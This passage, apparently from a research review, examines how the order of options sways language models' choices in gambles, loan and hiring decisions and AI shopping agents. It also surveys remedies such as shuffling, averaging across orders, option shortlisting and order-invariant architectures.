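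Suppose a network represents the first option accurately but treats the second as closer to a typical option. If a typical option is worth $50 and both options are worth $100, it might value the first at $100 and the second at $75, and choose the first. If both are worth $10, it might value them at $10 and $30, and choose the second. Its choice would then shift with the options' quality, as Yin and colleagues found, even if it had no preference for either position. Li and Epley explain people's choices in the same way, except that in their account the first option is the less clear one. No experiment has tested this explanation in language models.

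The table lists the possible causes, the most direct intervention on each and whether the cause could affect a choice between two one-line gambles.

| Possible cause | What experimenters changed | Could it affect two short gambles? |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the first option without the second | Attention between two answers | Yes, at any length |
| Early text gains influence over many layers | Number of layers in small networks | Yes, but probably little between neighbouring lines |
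| Position encodings weaken distant text | Type of encoding in small networks | Yes with a strong penalty, hardly with slow-turning RoPE |
| Training rewards recall from one or both ends | Training task | Only as a learned tendency to favour one end |
| Early information survives in special channels | Mamba's long-memory channels | Unlikely, since little has time to fade |
| The model prefers a letter | Labels on the two actions | Yes, whenever the options have letters |

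None of these interventions used gambles. In the closest one, from Wang and colleagues, the model compares two answers and chooses one, but the answers are much longer than a line and one of them is correct. A more direct test would block attention between two gambles in an open-weight model, measure whether b changes, and vary the letters separately.

One-way encoding might also help explain why reasoning models are less sensitive to order. When a model works out both expected values before answering, the tokens it writes come after both gambles and can draw on both, so the comparison no longer depends only on how the network encoded each gamble in the prompt. Ge and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't separate it from the effect of mathematical training.

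### Do models copy order effects from people?

A rival explanation is that models learn order effects from human writing. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, an older open-weight model, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and found that it recalled facts at the start and end of a list better than those in the middle. He suggests that people organise their writing in ways that suit human memory, and that models learn these patterns from the text.

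Janik gives two arguments against an architectural cause of the recency effect. First, the smallest of several related models showed none, although it had the same kind of position encoding as the others. Second, GPT-J's recall was poor when the question immediately followed the list, and improved when up to about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" separated them. If the encoding simply favoured nearby text, recall should have been best without the filler.

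These are good reasons to think recency is partly learned, but they aren't evidence against the causal mask as a source of primacy. Primacy appeared in every size of model Janik tested, as we would expect if it came from the architecture. Salvatore and colleagues also produced both effects by training models on random nouns, which have none of the structure people give to stories. So neither effect requires training on human text, though such text may still contribute to both in commercial models.

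Janik wanted to compare transformers with an equally capable model of a different design, but none existed at the time. Mamba now offers something close to that comparison. It shows primacy and recency effects without attention, so the common cause could be training on human text. But Mamba also processes text in one direction, as GPT-style transformers do, and that could be the common cause instead.

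Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed that models can copy human choices, which is different from copying the structure of human writing. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 how people in a made-up experiment had responded to coin-flip gambles, then offered the models the same gambles. When the people were described as loss-averse, giving losses more weight than equal gains, the models became more loss-averse too. Whether the experiment supposedly had 43 or 10,583 participants made almost no difference.

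In another test, GPT-4o read the abstract of a paper reporting that people weight losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains. It then weighted losses about 1.79 times as heavily, compared with 1.09 times when it read no abstract. But its instructions were to use only the information provided, so it may have been following them. Both tests included the human behaviour in the prompt and neither concerned order, so they are only indirect evidence that models acquire order effects by copying people during training.

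If models copied people's order effects, their effects should resemble people's. Sometimes they do, as in GPT-4o's guilt ratings. But models showed recency when they rated people from lists of traits, where Asch's students had shown primacy. Horowitz and Plonsky's models lacked the wave pattern that people show after a rare event, and order effects shift with quality in opposite directions in models and people. Imitation alone seems unlikely to produce these reversals.

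The differences are weaker evidence against the idea that models learn order effects from the way people arrange text. Writers often put the best item at the top of a list and, as Bessis and colleagues suggest, put updates later. A model that learned both conventions could favour the first option in a list and the last piece of evidence in a case, even if no human reader did the same. Researchers could test this by training identical small networks on texts that differ only in where the better option appears.

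## What order effects do to high-stakes automated decisions

A company that automates a decision usually uses one prompt template for every case. If the template puts the older of two applications first, a model that leans towards the first option will consistently favour older applications. Because these errors all favour the same side, they don't cancel out over many cases, as random errors partly do.

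Suppose a bank's model chooses which of two applicants gets a loan, and does this 100,000 times with a flip rate of 10%. In 90,000 cases, the same applicant gets the loan in either order. In the other 10,000, reversing the order would give the loan to the other applicant. If the model picks the first-listed applicant in 8,000 of those cases and the second-listed in 2,000, first-listed applicants get 6,000 more of those loans than second-listed applicants.

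The bank could easily overlook this. If the 90,000 stable decisions split evenly between the two positions, first-listed applicants get 53% of all loans, which looks close to fair.

### Probabilities and thresholds

Order can also change what a system does without changing the model's most probable answer, because software often acts on the probability itself. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% sends the request to a person, even though automatic handling is still the most probable option.

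The example's numbers are illustrative, but Jev's probabilities do move this much. Order never changed Jev's answer to the original conjunction problem, but a system with a 90% threshold would typically accept that answer in one order (93.6% probability) and query it in the other (86.5%).

If 5,000 of 100,000 requests had a probability between 80% and 86%, a new layout that lowered every probability by six points would send all 5,000 to a person instead of the software, even though the flip rate would still be zero. This would waste staff time. A layout that raised the probabilities would be more worrying in medicine or lending, because more cases would skip human review.

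### Choices between people

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models chose between two people in 24 scenarios. In half of the scenarios the chosen person benefited, for example by getting a promotion, a mortgage or a donor organ, and in the other half the chosen person lost out, for example through a layoff, an eviction or an arrest.

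Each scenario had 50 pairs of AI-written documents, such as application letters or managers' reports. In each pair, one document had a man's name and the other a woman's. Every model received each pair twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The model named the person it chose and could explain why.

In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the first-listed person in 57.2% of 23,983 decisions. Most models had this preference. The models also chose the woman in 56.4% of the same decisions, which makes the order effect about as large as the gender effect. The models answered with a name, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the order effect.

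On these figures, moving from second place to first raises a person's average chance of selection from 42.8% to 57.2%. If that held for 100,000 decisions, reversing the order of every pair would change who receives the benefit in at least 14,400 cases.

However, the experiment exchanged the genders without swapping the documents' positions, so the first documents might have been slightly better by chance. Rozado's significance test treats all the decisions as independent, but if every model saw the same documents, the twelve scenarios have only 600 pairs. In the worst case, where all the models agree on every pair, chance would typically move the first-place share about two percentage points from 50%. A gap of 7.2 points is still unlikely to be luck, provided the documents were in random order.

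Rozado reports that order effects were much weaker or absent in the unfavourable scenarios, but gives no figures. This counts against the idea that the models just tend to name the first person they read about. If they did, they would have picked that person more often for layoffs as well as promotions. The result partly matches the résumé experiments of Yin and colleagues, but their models favoured the last of two weak candidates, and Rozado doesn't report such a reversal. The two studies also varied different things. In Rozado's scenarios, layoffs have worse consequences than promotions, and the documents behind them are more likely to describe someone with problems at work, so we can't tell which difference weakened the order effect.

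Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) also describes a marked positional bias, in an earlier experiment where 22 models compared job candidates' résumés.

The favourable scenarios include medical triage, organ transplants, mortgages and venture investment, but Rozado pools all twelve when reporting the order effect. The 57.2% is therefore an average, and the figure for triage or mortgages could be higher or lower. The advantage for women varied by scenario and was not statistically significant in the two medical ones.

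Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment gives a more direct estimate for investments. Based on how strongly Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first option, an automated adviser built on that model could lean towards a fund that earns up to $450 a year less on $10,000 than an equally risky one, just because the worse fund comes first.

### When the order follows a trait

Rozado alternated whether a man or a woman was listed first, so the order effect favoured neither sex. Real systems often sort their lists by name, date or price, and an order effect then favours whichever entry comes first.

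Listing candidates alphabetically can turn an order effect into an ethnic disparity. Suppose one ethnic group's surnames tend to come earlier in the alphabet, so its members are listed first in 60% of their pairings with another group. With Rozado's average order effect, in which the first candidate is chosen 57.2% of the time, their chance of being chosen is 0.6 × 57.2% + 0.4 × 42.8% = 51.4%, even if ethnicity has no direct effect on the model's choice. Over 100,000 such pairs, they would be chosen about 2,900 more times than members of the other group.

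Rozado recommends hiding names and other demographic cues from the model. If the software sorted the list by name before hiding the names, some candidates would still have an advantage because of their position. A laboratory test with shuffled candidates would miss this advantage, because it exists only in the order the company uses.

Rozado also points out that AI systems will have to comply with the law where they operate, such as civil rights law in the United States. A company might check for discrimination by comparing the selection rates of different groups. With enough cases, this would reveal the surname effect, but it would miss an order effect unrelated to any group, even if order determined the outcome of thousands of cases.

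Sorting by date has a similar effect. If a company lists job applications in order of arrival, a model with a primacy effect favours people who heard about the job early, perhaps because they know someone at the company. In an emergency department, the patient at the top of the list may have waited longest, which can be a legitimate reason to choose them. But the model would be weighing waiting time only by accident, and a new model with a recency effect would favour the latest arrivals.

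When a shop sorts products by price, the same agent can look thrifty or extravagant depending on the order. Sorting by popularity helps products that are already popular, because their high position brings them more sales. This may partly explain why choices concentrated on a few titles in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, and it may explain much more of the concentration among people than among AI agents.

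### Purchases by AI agents

Shopping agents offer the best evidence on the value of a list position, because prices let the effect be measured in money. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop that placed products randomly in a grid, so better products weren't more likely to be at the top. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, but about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving it from the bottom right to the top left corner gave only half that gain.

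By the paper's estimates, a seller who moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price and Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 would still choose the product as often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could charge only about 17% more.

Sellers often have to pay for a place at the top, and their listing then carries a "Sponsored" tag, which made all three agents less likely to buy. The table combines the effects of tag and row. Its last two columns are calculated from the study's coefficients, assuming the two effects add in the log-odds.

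| Agent | Price rise that the top row offsets | Price cut needed to offset the tag | Price rise possible with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 100% | 8% | about 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 100% | 14% | about 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 11% | about 4% |

So paying for the top row would help a seller a lot with two of the agents and hardly at all with the third.

The position effect persisted when a plain text list replaced the web page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured first place, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third. The study also found that position biases vary between versions of a model, so a company that upgrades its purchasing agent may change which suppliers benefit, even if its list stays the same.

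Effects elsewhere are smaller. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose from lists of hotels and, on average, recommended those in second to fifth place between 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points less often than those in first. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored first place by about 26 points. Even the average effect could matter to a hotel. If a model always recommends one of five hotels, these figures imply a 22.4% chance for the first and an 18.7% chance for the fifth, so the first would get about 20% more recommendations than the fifth.

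### Two tests with models from 2026

Order effects persist in newer models. In autumn 2026, Search Engine Journal published a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 that used real products from the catalogue of the e-commerce company Shopify. For each of eight skincare searches, each model chose from the same 20 products ten times in the catalogue's order and ten times in reverse.

Haiku chose the catalogue's top product 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times when it came last. Sonnet's count fell from 15 to 11, which could be chance. The change came mostly from a few searches. In a search for mineral sunscreen, all three models almost stopped choosing the top product when it moved to the end, and Haiku and Opus did the same with lip balm. None of the models mentioned position in their reasons, so a shopper who read those reasons would not have noticed the effect.

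The models were told in the prompt that the products came from Shopify's catalogue, so they could reasonably have taken the first result as the catalogue's best match. Reversing the list also reversed that signal, so this test can't distinguish a position bias from a sensible inference about the ranking. In six other searches, Haiku chose the top result 8% of the time, Opus 20% and Sonnet never, so the models weren't simply taking whatever came first.

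The test also shows how uniform an automated buyer's choices can be. In those six searches, Sonnet gave an average of 94% of its choices to one product, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. If changing the order changes the product a model usually picks, most of the customers who use that model will get a different product.

A second test shuffled the products at random, so their order did not reflect any ranking. For Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for Christmas presents in November 2026. In about half of the 6,156 trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of any other listing's. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% when it was listed anywhere else.

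Claude Opus never bought the fake deal in any position. Order affected whether the other models bought it, and a shopper who falls for a fake deal may get nothing for the money.

### Who controls the list

A platform that knows about order effects can use them. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, distinguish what a seller controls, such as the wording of a listing, from the order of the listings, which the platform controls. They measure the influence of each by raising the favoured product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time.

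In their wording tests, six types of wording each won at least 95% of choices when the two products cost the same, but the price rise needed to cancel each effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Testing only at equal prices would have made all six look equally strong, and it could also hide differences in strength between layouts.

Order also affects which products an agent looks at. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviews 200 purchases by AI agents and finds that the failed ones often ended after the agent had compared only a few visible products. The agents often stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. A shop could exploit this by filling the top of the results with poor products, however well the agent compared the ones it saw.

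*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents do the buying. In its equation for the agent's choices, a top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price amount to only about 0.15, so position is bound to decide most purchases. These numbers are assumptions, based partly on the mock shop results and partly on a study of how accurately models use information from different parts of a prompt, which doesn't measure preference. The simulation can show how a market might behave if position mattered this much, but it isn't evidence that position has such a large effect.

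### When an order effect costs little

Order effects may do little harm, because order mostly matters when the options are nearly equal and choosing the wrong one loses little. There is good evidence for this. Buchanan and Foster, for example, found that order never determined the choice between two portfolios when one was clearly better. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also finds that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product.

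We can estimate the loss with a made-up example. A model adds $20 to the value of whichever of two options comes first, then picks the option with the higher total. The true difference in value between the options is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The model picks the worse option only when that option comes first and the difference is under $20.

| Situation | Wrong choices | Average loss when wrong | Average loss per decision |
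|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, first place worth $20 | 10% | $10 | $1 |
| Random order, first place worth $40 | 20% | $20 | $4 |
| Worse option always first, first place worth $20 | 20% | $10 | $2 |
| Two identical products, first seller raises the price by just under $20 | 100% | almost $20 | almost $20 |

With a random order and a $20 advantage, the average loss is only $1 per decision. Doubling the advantage quadruples the loss, because the model makes more mistakes and each one costs more. The loss is largest when a seller can set the price, because the seller in first place can deliberately keep the options close, charging as much as it can while still being chosen.

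The reply also assumes that options that look about equally good to the model are about equally good for the shopper. The fake deals had the best rating and the lowest price, which made them strong contenders for most of the models, but they were much worse for the shopper than any honest listing.

A choice between two people can matter little to an organisation but a lot to the person it turns down. An employer loses almost nothing by picking either of two equally good applicants, but only one of them gets the job. Tossing a coin would give both the same chance, whereas a fixed order favours the same people each time, and neither applicant can tell that this is happening.

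The reply works well for something like choosing between similar brands of printer paper from a shuffled list. It is much weaker if someone with an interest in the result controls the order or if the model misjudges what the options are worth, and it does little for an applicant who loses a close contest.

### Comparison with human deciders

People show order effects too, so replacing them with a model may not make matters worse. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) provides some direct evidence from shopping, comparing five models over 7,000 sessions with data on real shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller, and they were least likely to inspect those in the middle, a pattern not seen in people.

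This can be consistent with *CAVEAT*'s finding that agents stop too early, because an agent can look at more products than a person would and still miss a good one far down the list.

A model with a smaller order effect is an improvement over a busy person working through the same list. It is not an improvement if the organisation used to assess each applicant separately and now has a model compare them in pairs, because pairing introduces an option order that didn't exist before.

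Human errors may also vary more from person to person. People share some leanings, such as favouring candidates at the top of a ballot, so their errors don't all cancel out. But ten recruiters are unlikely to have exactly the same leaning, whereas ten companies can easily use the same model. Suppose an applicant is tied with one rival at each of ten companies. If each company breaks the tie at random, the applicant has about a 0.1% chance of losing all ten. If all ten companies use a model that gives ties to the first person listed, and all list applicants alphabetically by surname, an applicant whose surname comes after every rival's will lose all ten.

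The comparison with people also depends on how a company sets up its model. Wadi and Ma found that order affected the agents' final choices mainly when the agents reasoned little before choosing. More reasoning reduced the disadvantage of the middle listings in every model that had it. Reasoning costs money, so a company may be tempted to limit it for routine decisions, which people are also least likely to check.

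## Ways to remove or reduce order effects

Shuffling the options before each decision is the remedy that takes the least compute, since it needs no extra calls to the model. It also stops a template from favouring the same side every time. Sellers can't pay for the top of a shuffled list, and applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet lose their advantage. In the bank's 10,000 order-dependent loan decisions, each applicant would get an even chance.

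Even with shuffling, order would still determine the decisions on those 10,000 loans. Yin and colleagues point out that shuffling only randomises which option benefits. The model from the earlier examples prefers a 50% chance of $200 to a sure $90, but its most probable answer is whichever option comes first. If the options are shuffled, that answer is equally likely to be either one.

Sorting the list alphabetically hides the order effect from a swap test without removing it. The flip rate falls to zero because the same options always produce the same prompt. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Prism-1* with fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, and sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z still changed 7% to 9% of the answers.

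### Asking in both orders

For the price of a second call, a user can ask in both orders and combine the results. With the gamble and the sure $90, there are several ways to do it:

| | Gamble first | Gamble second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the gamble | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 (mean) |
| Probability of the gamble | 82% | 38% | 60% (mean) |
| Most probable answer | Gamble | Sure $90 | Tie |

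Averaging the gamble's log-odds over the two orders cancels the position term, which adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other. The remaining 0.5 is the model's true preference and corresponds to a probability of 62%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 60%, which is slightly too close to even but still favours the gamble. Combining only the final answers loses this preference, because the model chooses the gamble in one order and rejects it in the other, giving a tie.

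Averaging probabilities also fails if the position effect is strong enough. In the earlier example with a position term of 5 and a sure $70, the average was 51%, which looks like indifference. The log-odds are 6.5 and −3.5, and their mean of 1.5 gives the correct 82%. Averaging log-odds is therefore better whenever the model's probabilities are available.

Averaging the log-odds over both orders assumes that being listed first helps both options equally. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the gamble would be 0.5 without any order effect. If first place added 1.4 to the gamble's log-odds but only 0.6 to the sure thing's, the average would be 0.9, and swapping the order could not reveal the error.

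### Longer lists

A list of n options has n! possible orders, which is 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. Averaging over all of them removes the order effect completely, but few users could make that many calls for more than four options. Rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position takes only n calls and cancels any fixed preference for a position.

Rotating the options doesn't cancel the influence of an option's neighbours. In the four rotations of ABCD, A comes directly before B three times. Adding the rotations of the reversed list, DCBA, would put each option before every other exactly half the time, but would require twice as many orderings.

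Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the order effects that remain after averaging a model's answers over rotations of the option list. They gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 four-option questions and compared the average over each list's rotations with the average over the rotations of its reverse. Averaging cut the flip rate from 42% to 19% for the smaller model and from 28% to 15% for the larger one. It also raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. Most of the accuracy gain came from adding a second order. Averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities and taking a majority vote were about equally accurate, but averaging log-probabilities left the fewest flips.

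Combining answers over other sets of orders can work better than using rotations. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), models that answer questions about audio did better with a majority vote over all orders than with one over rotations. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured the gap between a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right in every order tested. With ten options, the gap was 8.7 points after averaging over ten rotations and 7.8 after averaging over eight random orders. They suspect that rotating the options preserves some bias because it keeps them in the same relative order.

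### Subtracting a fixed lean

Estimating the effect of position once and subtracting it from every later answer takes less compute. This works if the model's lean toward a position is the same for every question, but often it isn't. Liu and colleagues tested one such correction on a small decision model, and the gap between its average and worst-case accuracy grew, on average, from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Ok and colleagues found that this kind of correction mainly reduces a model's overall lean, while combining the answers from a list and its reverse mainly reduces how often the answer changes with the order.

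Subtracting a position estimate could also fail with risky choices. Buchanan and Foster's estimate for Qwen 3 8B changed sign between two sets of menus, so subtracting the first estimate from the answers on the second set would have increased the model's lean towards the last option.

### Sampling at a higher temperature

Many commercial models return an answer without its probability. For these models, Yin and colleagues recommend sampling repeatedly in both orders at temperature 1, the method that revealed fragile preferences in their experiments. In the $200 example, the model would choose the gamble 60% of the time across both orders, whereas at temperature 0 the two options tie. A larger majority indicates a stronger preference.

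The drawback is that reliably distinguishing a 60% share from an even split takes roughly 200 calls. If the model returns probabilities, two calls give the same information.

If a model almost always picks the option in the same position even at temperature 1, a higher temperature could help, because temperature divides the log-odds. At temperature 5, the log-odds of 6.5 and −3.5 from the earlier example become 1.3 and −0.7, so the model picks the gamble 79% of the time when it comes first and 33% when it comes second. Averaging these log-odds and multiplying by 5 recovers the true value of 1.5. This works only if the service allows such a high temperature and the model still answers sensibly.

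Yin and colleagues also suggest using the order effect as a warning that a decision may need human review. A strong preference for the first option may mean that both options are good, and a strong preference for the last may mean that both are poor. The preference reverses at a different quality level in each model, so a company would have to find that level for its own model and check it again after every upgrade.

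### Scoring each option alone

If a model never sees the options together, their order can't affect its answer. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four models score each exam answer separately from 0 to 100 and took the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. This method needs one call per option, and it was more accurate than the ordinary format in only three of the eight combinations of model and exam.

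Ties were part of the problem, because most of the models gave scores in multiples of 5. On MMLU, the tie-breaking rule determined whether the answer was right for 5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions and 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The method also did badly on questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense without the other options.

Separate scoring should work better for gambles than for exam questions, because a gamble's expected value depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities. A model can therefore put a dollar value on each gamble without seeing the alternatives. Dollar values should also produce fewer ties than rough scores out of 100. But the order of facts within a description can still affect the value the model gives. Hämäläinen's models rated job candidates separately and still tended to favour those whose good traits came last.

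### Consider, then choose

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) combine scoring each option separately with comparing the options. They first measured how order effects grow with the length of the list. When Qwen3-8B had to identify what a bank customer wanted, shuffling the options once changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty. Averaging over rotations of the list reduced these rates to 0.3% and 10.3%. Rotations cover both orders of two options but only a tiny fraction of the possible orders of twenty.

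The model then judged each option alone, by answering whether it was correct, and the options were ranked by the log-odds of "yes". When shuffling a list of twenty options changed the model's answer, at least one of the two answers was among the top three in this ranking over 90% of the time. Changes were also most common when the model was unsure. A shuffle changed more than a third of Qwen's answers when the top option had a probability below 80% in the separate judgements, compared with 7% when it had at least 99.9%. The model's confidence when it saw the whole list averaged at least 93% in both cases, so it did little to predict which answers would change.

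The low-ranked options still influenced the answers. Rearranging only the top three options changed 14.0% of Qwen's answers, and rearranging only the other seventeen changed 15.3%. The answers mostly switched among the leading options, partly because the options around them had moved.

The Runoff method drops the weak options before comparing the rest. It scores each option alone and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then lists these options by score, asks the model to choose among them in every rotation of the list, and averages the log-probabilities. Neither step uses the original order, so that order can't affect the answer as long as the model responds identically to identical requests.

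With K options and m candidates, Runoff has the model read K + m² entries, compared with K² for rotating the full list. For twenty options and four candidates, that is 36 entries instead of 400. On the banking questions, Qwen took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with full rotation. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower than rotation, and it is always slower than asking once. The table gives averages over five datasets.

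| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotations | Accuracy, Runoff | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, rotations | Flip rate, Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

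Jev's remaining flips come from slight variation between identical calls. Runoff's accuracy is close to rotation's, but it is slightly less accurate on reasoning questions, where the shortlist more often misses the right answer. With Gemma, it was also slightly less accurate than asking once. The comparison step is still worthwhile, since average accuracy for the two open-weight models was 63.3% with separate scores alone and 69.0% with the full method.

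Huang and colleagues also added Runoff to an agent that operates a computer. The agent solved 27 of 316 tasks with one model and 14 with another, compared with 21 and 9 without Runoff. They ran each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

Runoff has no advantage for a choice between two gambles. It keeps both options, so the procedure is the same as in the $200 example, presenting them in both orders and averaging the log-probabilities. Runoff is more useful when there are many options, such as a page of products or a pile of applications.

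### Networks that ignore the order

Developers can also change the network itself. In *tree attention*, the network processes each option using only the question and that option's own text, and every option starts at the same position number. A final token then attends to all the options to make the choice. When Wang and colleagues blocked only the attention between answers, their models still showed position bias, so the design also needs the equal starting positions.

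Liu and colleagues compared this design with other remedies on a decision model built from Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives averages over seven datasets. The drop is average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every order tested.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Drop | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1× |
| Training twice on reshuffled options | 68.6% | 9.8 points | 1× |
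| Averaging eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 8× |
| Runoff | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Encoding options without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Tree attention is clearly the best option for anyone who can train the model, since it removes the order effect without lowering average accuracy. Adding it after training lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points. Runoff looks much slower here than in Huang and colleagues' tests. On ten-option questions it was slower than full rotation, so its speed advantage depends on the implementation as well as the length of the list.

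Reshuffling the training examples helped little. Teng and colleagues got a larger improvement, but after three rounds of training on shuffled lists, shuffling a list once still changed about 6% of their models' answers. Training without shuffling may still do harm. According to *Maya a1* (2026), the training scripts for Laya keep the options in their original order unless the developer chooses otherwise, which lets the model learn a preference for a position. This might be one reason Laya changed so many of its tool choices when Li reversed the options.

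Teng and colleagues' design, Prism-1, separates the options more fully than tree attention does, because no part of the network processes two options together. It scores each option separately and computes the probabilities from those scores, so adding a poor third option can't change which of the first two ranks higher. With the other methods they tested, an adversary who could try ten irrelevant options changed the choice among the original options in 4% to 34% of questions.

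Prism-1 scored 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, about the same as ordinary models with the same training (80.4% and 77.9%). When Teng and colleagues counted only answers that were right both before and after the options were shuffled, Prism-1 was ahead by 1.6 points with Gemma and 3.7 with Qwen. But it needs fine-tuning, and like any method that scores each option separately, it is poorly suited to questions with a "none of the above" option.

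*Set-LLM* (2025) also makes a language model insensitive to the order of a set, though Prism-1 was 4.0 and 5.9 points more accurate than Teng and colleagues' version of Set-LLM. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by changing how the model assigns positions. It also routes each input according to whether its order matters, which would be important for a loan file that lists events in the order they happened.

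None of these studies tested gambles. The designs also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on its supplier or on prompts.

### Reasoning and calculation

Asking a model to reason before it answers sometimes helps. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU, reasoning cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate from 20% to 13% and raised its accuracy by 7 points. Qwen2.5 7B gained little accuracy and flipped slightly more often. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy became almost equal across positions, but it still flipped on 53% of questions, compared with 55% before. A test that checked only whether the model favored certain positions would have missed these remaining flips.

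Adding rotation to reasoning can improve accuracy more than reasoning alone. Llama's accuracy was 59% when it answered directly, 66% with reasoning, and 71% with reasoning and a majority vote over rotations.

For described gambles, the natural approach is to instruct the model to write out both expected values before choosing. Ge and colleagues found almost no order effects in the reasoning models they tested, which is encouraging, but they didn't test this instruction.

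A still safer method is to have the model extract the payoffs and probabilities and let ordinary software do the arithmetic. The user then has to specify an attitude to risk. Someone with the exponent σ = 0.76 from the earlier example values the gamble at $80 and should take the sure $90, while a risk-neutral person should take the gamble.

If the order of the facts in a case file leads a model to misjudge the odds, arithmetic can't correct them. Stern instructions also did little to reduce this effect in Bessis and colleagues' criminal cases. When the model is given a sequence of past payoffs, software can replace the sequence with totals, such as "paid $200 in 11 of 20 rounds". Unlike shuffling card decks, this removes the order of outcomes entirely, but it also discards useful information if the odds have changed over time.

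### Acting only when the orders agree

For important choices between two options, a sensible procedure is to ask the model twice, in separate conversations, with the order of the options reversed, and to act on its answer only if it picks the same option both times. Otherwise a person should decide, seeing the options in a random order because order affects people's choices too.

The model should give its most probable answer in each order. If it samples its answers instead, they can agree by chance. In the $200 example, it would pick the gamble in both orders 31% of the time and the sure $90 in both orders 11% of the time, so 42% of cases would go unreviewed. If it gives its most probable answer in that example, its two answers always differ, and the case always goes to a person.

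The bank would need 200,000 calls and 10,000 reviews for its 100,000 loans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of purchases whose values differ by up to $100, if the first option had a $20 advantage, 20% of cases would go to review and the rest would contain no errors. But choosing at random in the reviewed cases would lose only $5 on average, so a review that costs more than $5 isn't worth it. Decisions about loans or jobs clearly justify a more expensive review.

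With more than two options, comparing only two orders misses many unstable answers. In Khan and colleagues' tests, it would have caught only about half of them. The smaller model's answer differed between two orders on 42% of questions, but changed in at least one of eight orders on 77%. For the larger model, the figures were 28% and 55%. Testing more orders helps, as does narrowing the options to a shortlist.

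Agents that take many steps need the check at every step, because one changed choice can lead to a different path. Liu and colleagues found that in web tasks, changing the order of the options gave nine of ten models more than a 50% chance of taking a different path by the tenth step.

Agreement across orders is also only a moderate sign that an answer is right. Khan and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones and checked which had more agreement across four orders. Counting ties as half, the right answer had more agreement 70% of the time for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one. The models' own confidence in a single order did almost as well. Ok and colleagues point out that checking whether answers change with order misses questions on which a model always gives the same wrong answer.

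Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer questions without seeing the options, then used software to find the option closest to its answer. The flip rate was zero, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 47%.

The swap test can't detect an error that occurs in both orders. A model that accepts a fake deal or favours a particular name wherever it appears will make the same choice each time. The test also misses the effect of evidence order if the facts in each file stay in the same sequence. A lender who compares two applicants should therefore also rearrange the facts within each file, keeping their dates, and send the case for review if the decision changes.
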